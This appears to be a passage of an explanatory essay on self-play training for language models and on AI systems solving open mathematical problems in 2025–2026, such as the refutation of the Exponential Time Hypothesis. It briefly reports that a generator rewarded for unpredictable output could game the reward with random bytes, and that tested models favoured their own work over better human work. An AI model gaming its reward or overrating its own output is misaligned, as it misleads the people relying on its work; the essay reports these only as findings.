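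The programs are in a version of Brainfuck with ten extra commands. In principle this language can express any computation, and Cowsik and colleagues adjusted it so that every string of commands runs without an error. That avoids the problem of random English, because even an untrained generator produces something to learn from. One program the generator found was

`+[.L>]`

The `+` sets a memory cell to 1. The loop then prints the cell, puts three times its value in the next cell (`L`) and moves there (`>`). The output is 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, with values wrapping around to zero after 255.

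Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator writes new programs, and the procedure adds some older ones and some with small random changes.
2. The programs run, and the learner trains on their output with the ordinary next-token loss.
3. The generator receives a reward for each program, and RL makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

Choosing the reward was the hard part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found difficult to predict, but a generator can make anything difficult by adding random bytes. They settled on

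r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ Δθ⟩|

where ∇L(y) is the direction in which output y would push the learner's weights, Δθ is how far the weights have moved since halfway through training so far, and P rescales each weight as the training procedure does. The brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, P is 1 for both, and recent training has moved them by (0.3, 0). A sequence that pushes them by (0.2, 0) scores 0.06. A sequence the learner has already mastered barely pushes them, so it scores close to 0. Random bytes might push them a lot in an unrelated direction, such as (0, 5), and would score 0. The generator therefore scores highest with output that extends what the learner has recently learned.

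### What the learner could predict

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. The table gives losses in bits per byte for models with 1 million weights. Lower is better, and guessing at random gives a loss of 8.

| Test data | Self-play | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
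| Code in the language C | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A model trained only on the output of small programs can predict music and code much better than chance, so some of what a model learns from human data must be structure that isn't specific to people. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the programs (middle column), the models kept between 74% and 83% of the improvement over random programs. Choosing the right programs to reward clearly helped, but other parts of the procedure, such as reusing and altering old programs, may have helped more.

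The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It became almost perfect at reversing strings and at looking up pairs it had just seen. In another test, it saw pairs of bytes followed by their sum, again wrapping round after 255. It began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half by eight. This is some of the clearest evidence that next-token prediction can produce a general procedure, because the learner had no human text to copy. The generator may well have written programs that add numbers, but the learner still had to infer from a few examples that the task was addition.

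The method is far behind ordinary pretraining as a way to learn language. Predicting English from a fixed table of character frequencies would take roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per byte, which is already better than self-play's 5.34. Large language models trained on text need about 1 bit or less. Size explains part of that gap, because larger self-play models did better and the largest had under 25 million weights. More self-play also cannot supply facts about the world, as Cowsik and colleagues say, so a model would still have to read what the capital of Australia is.

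Cowsik and colleagues emphasise how the loss falls as computation grows. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 25% of the loss on text that self-play can remove at all, compared with 10–20% in published results for ordinary training. Self-play improves faster by this measure, but it is heading towards a much higher final loss. They also used results on text and DNA to choose training settings, so natural data had a small influence even though the models never trained on it.

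Self-play may be more useful as preparation for other training. A model with 24.4 million weights needed 320 million tokens of real recordings after self-play, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. These figures exclude the self-play itself, and the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. A simpler method, training on sequences from randomly generated grammars, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

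### Why the gains level off

AlphaGo Zero kept improving over millions of games, but self-play with language models has usually stalled much sooner, partly because the games are too simple. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so once a model has mastered the game, every reward is the same and the model has nothing left to learn from it. Richer games should delay this, which is one argument for collections as large as GlyphBench.

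Kuba and colleagues also accept that where no certain check exists, the quality of the reward model limits how good the Solver can become. Their reward model stands in for human preferences, so their system is still subject to the limit that Silver and Sutton describe, even though it trains on no human instructions.

Rewarding a model for setting problems is as hard as rewarding it for solving them. A model rewarded for setting difficult problems can produce nonsense or noise. The rule in *Absolute Zero* excludes impossible problems but not pointless ones, since a program with dozens of arbitrary steps may be solved one time in eight and teach very little. The reward that Cowsik and colleagues chose deals with this more directly. When they trained fresh learners on programs from different stages of the generator's training, the later programs led to better predictions of text, sound and images,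 so the generator was still producing useful programs.

Zhao and colleagues see reason for optimism because larger models gained more from self-play. Their coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, and only the smallest seemed to level off on the kinds of problem it practised. If this trend continues, the plateaus may be due more to small model size than to self-play. But larger models have also learned more from human text, so the results are consistent with self-play mostly bringing out abilities the models gained in pretraining.

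Silver and Sutton would look for new information outside the computer, in experiments, measurements and the results of a system's own actions. That would remove the limits of a small game or a human judge. But it would also lose much of what made self-play practical in Go, where a program can try moves quickly and without risk. A laboratory experiment may take weeks and produce an ambiguous result.

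## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

Mathematics has much of what made self-play work in Go. A computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a finished game, and many problems remain unsolved. A model that solves one of these can't have recalled the solution unless someone had already published it and specialists had overlooked it.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. A published solution is much less likely to go unnoticed when the problem is famous and many specialists work on it.

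A long proof can look right and still be wrong, so many recent results come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It doesn't check whether the theorem as typed is the one people had in mind, so a person still has to. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so this shows how much formal work a model can do but not whether it can discover a proof.

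### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that applies the method of AlphaZero to Lean. Its equivalent of a board position is a goal, which is a statement it still needs to prove. Its moves are tactics, lines of Lean that simplify the goal or break it into smaller ones.

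For example, suppose the goal is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². An induction tactic replaces this goal with two others, to show that the formula holds for n = 0 and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The second reduces to n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which a tactic for routine algebra can prove.

In AlphaProof, a language model suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try next. The model first learned by imitating code, mathematical text and Lean proofs written by people. The researchers then used another model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained on these using RL, with rewards for proving or disproving them. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants of each one and trained on those before returning to the original.

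AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest, which only five of more than 600 contestants solved. A geometry program solved a fourth problem, and together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. People also had to translate the problems into Lean.

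The problems were new, so AlphaProof can't have recalled their solutions. But the organisers choose problems that a very good student can solve in a few hours with school-level techniques, so recombining known techniques explains these successes well. Solutions to open problems are harder to explain this way, because experts who know the published techniques have already tried those problems without success.

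### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a hypothesis that theoretical computer scientists had relied on since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that 许 (2026) explains with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

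Every extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n switches, instead of the 2ⁿ needed to try every setting. For 100 switches, that reduces roughly 10³⁰ steps to 10²¹, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

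The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed, says that this can't be avoided. There is some number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

2^(cn)

steps on the hardest inputs. A cleverer algorithm might lower the exponent from 0.7n to 0.1n, but there would be a limit below which no algorithm could go. Researchers used ETH to show that many other problems were hard too.

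The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If there are m rules, the new algorithm takes at most

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides constant factors. The exponent is now n multiplied by something that shrinks towards zero as n grows, which ETH rules out. The table shows how slowly it shrinks, with logarithms in base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1.

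| Number of switches | Exponent, as a multiple of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.32 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The real constants are much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm had to be discovered by mathematical argument, not by running programs and noticing that one was faster. Szeider also checked the theorem that OpenAI wrote in Lean and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

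The result doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow points out that it doesn't even improve the best algorithms for some well-known problems related to 3-SAT, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

### What was already in the literature

The algorithm counts the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. Counting sounds harder, but it lets the algorithm use algebra. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof, and Cook quotes its four main ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

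Sparsification replaces a long list of rules with a collection of shorter lists, each with only a few rules per switch. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed it more than two decades ago while studying the same hypothesis. Bounding occurrences, a standard step, means rewriting a puzzle so that no switch appears in more than a few rules.

Interpolation is also an old tool for counting. Take two switches, x and y, and two rules: "x is up or y is up" and "x is down or y is up". Give each setting the weight t^b, where b is the number of rules it breaks. Two of the four settings break no rule and two break one, so the total weight is

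P(t) = 2 + 2t

At t = 0, every setting that breaks a rule has a weight of zero, so P(0) is the number of solutions, which is 2 here. If a program can't compute P(0) directly but can compute P(1) = 4 and P(2) = 6, it can draw a straight line through those two points and read off the value at zero. Rational interpolation does the same for functions that are one polynomial divided by another.

The most likely places to find something new are therefore spectral replacement and the way the four parts fit together, though people had already done some of the groundwork there too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists 92 references, many of them about tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers used to study fast matrix multiplication. One is a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski, who showed that sufficiently fast methods for tensors would refute another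 hardness hypothesis, about covering a set with as few subsets as possible. So some specialists already knew that this kind of algebra might refute assumptions like ETH. The references don't show what the model relied on during its search, though, because Anthropic's researchers and Claude reworked the presentation afterwards.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave another proof, 18 pages long, which they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. The refutation evidently didn't need a large new theory. But Mazor and Pass had the advantage of knowing that ETH was false, and for 27 years nobody else had found a proof, including the people who proposed the hypothesis.

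The ETH result therefore seems best explained as a recombination of known methods, although at a level no expert had reached. Specialists may soon be able to say whether any single step is unprecedented, because the group working on OpenAI's proof plans to produce a fully readable version and hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026.

### How the models found it

Anthropic says that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (about 10 million words). OpenAI's model found a similar result independently at about the same time.

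Recombination also makes it easier to explain why two models found the proof within weeks of each other. If the methods were already available, both companies' models may have become good enough to combine them at about the same time. We wouldn't expect such close timing if the proof had depended on a rare insight.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data and explains that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. For ETH, it asked Ryan Williams of MIT, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. This is some evidence against plain imitation, because a model that mainly copied mathematical papers should at least have written in their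 style. RL that rewards correct proofs does little to make them readable.

### Results that contradicted expert opinion

The ETH result was one of several that autumn. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems on October 6. He says the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have received more than 3,700. The problems it solved may well be those for which existing methods happened to be enough.

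David Harvey, a mathematician at UNSW Sydney, was in an unusually good position to judge one of them. In 2021, he and Joris van der Hoeven published the fastest known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers, which takes about n log n steps. Most specialists believed that nobody could improve on this. The AI's method takes about

n · (log n)^(1−ε)

steps, where ε was 2^−182 in the first write-up. That is no help in practice, but Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls it an enormous theoretical improvement, exponentially larger than the ones people had made since 1971. He had not checked the proof in detail but found the result plausible.

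Harvey says that the new method builds directly on the 2021 one, so the approach isn't wholly new, but the new method takes it much further than its inventors did. Human mathematics usually advances in the same way, so building on earlier work isn't by itself evidence that a model lacks originality.

Harvey gave up on reading the paper and learned its argument by questioning Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model. He argues that the model understood the paper, because it correctly answered detailed technical questions about it, which is how he would judge a colleague. The paper was two weeks old, so the model can't have been recalling explanations from its training data. But Harvey understood only a small part of the argument himself, so he couldn't check many of the answers.

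The same release contained a faster method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n makes the work eight times as long. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, at which doubling n makes the work 5.2 times as long. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, which reduces that factor to 4.8. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a second result from November, which proves that no method can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

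In all three cases, the models proved something that most specialists thought false or unlikely. A model that only imitated what people write about these questions would have repeated the common opinion, just as a chess model trained on weak players repeats a mistake that most of them share. But going against expert opinion doesn't necessarily require better judgement about what is true. A system can try both to prove and to disprove a statement, as AlphaProof does, and keep whichever proof the checker accepts.

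### Two more famous conjectures

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

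Mathematicians had already translated the conjecture into the statement that if a polynomial's values are bounded and vary a good deal, at least one input has a large effect on them. They had also proved a weak version, in which the guaranteed effect shrinks exponentially as the polynomial's degree rises. The model therefore started with a precise statement to prove and a partial result. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, writes that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The proof is therefore unlikely to rest on ideas entirely foreign to them, although following a step is much easier than thinking of it.

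The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, apart from a regular, well-understood family. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The Associated Press reported the proof in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Voss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* that the Lean files run to 250,000 pages. It is hard to separate old ideas from new ones in a proof that long, and some of the ideas may have been Alpöge's, so this case is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

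An earlier attempt shows more clearly how a model searches. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands in total. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to the zeta function. The two sessions used 31 million tokens.

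### Research problems with answers kept offline

When a company announces that its AI has solved problems, outsiders can't easily tell how often it failed. Mathematicians can avoid this by choosing the problems themselves. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs off the internet, except in encrypted form, until a deadline about a week later.

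OpenAI judged that an internal model had probably solved at least five of the ten problems. It initially counted a sixth, but changed its mind after the mathematicians and others examined the proof. None of the ten had a Lean proof, so people had to check each attempt by reading it.

These questions are closer to a researcher's ordinary work than a famous conjecture is, and nobody selected them because a model had solved them. The proofs were encrypted, so a model could not have recalled them. But a model may have adapted the proof of a very similar published theorem, as people often do to answer such questions.

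### What a checker adds

None of these results shows what imitation alone can do. AlphaProof combined imitation with RL, search and a checker. The internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably also went through RL, and they worked on the open problems at great length. It is unknown whether RL taught them new skills or made existing ones more reliable.

Checking each step of a proof can make an almost hopeless search manageable. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate results, and a model proves each one correctly on 1% of its attempts. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a program checks each result separately, the model can keep the correct ones and needs about 100 attempts for each, or 1,000 in all. The finished proof may be one that no person had found, even if every step is ordinary.

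Most research has no such checker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

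This looks very different from the model that tried 650 ideas and then started again. The missing checker may be part of the reason, because a model gains little from producing more ideas if it can't tell which ones are good. But the comparison isn't controlled. Epoch AI tested publicly available models, while most of the mathematical results came from internal ones, and probably none of Epoch AI's tasks received 14 million tokens of work.

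Fortnow is sceptical about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He states this as a belief, without arguing for it, and admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would soon find proofs itself.

Epoch AI's results suggest that models can't yet judge their own ideas reliably enough to do without an outside checker, though they might eventually. The models preferred their own output to better work by people.
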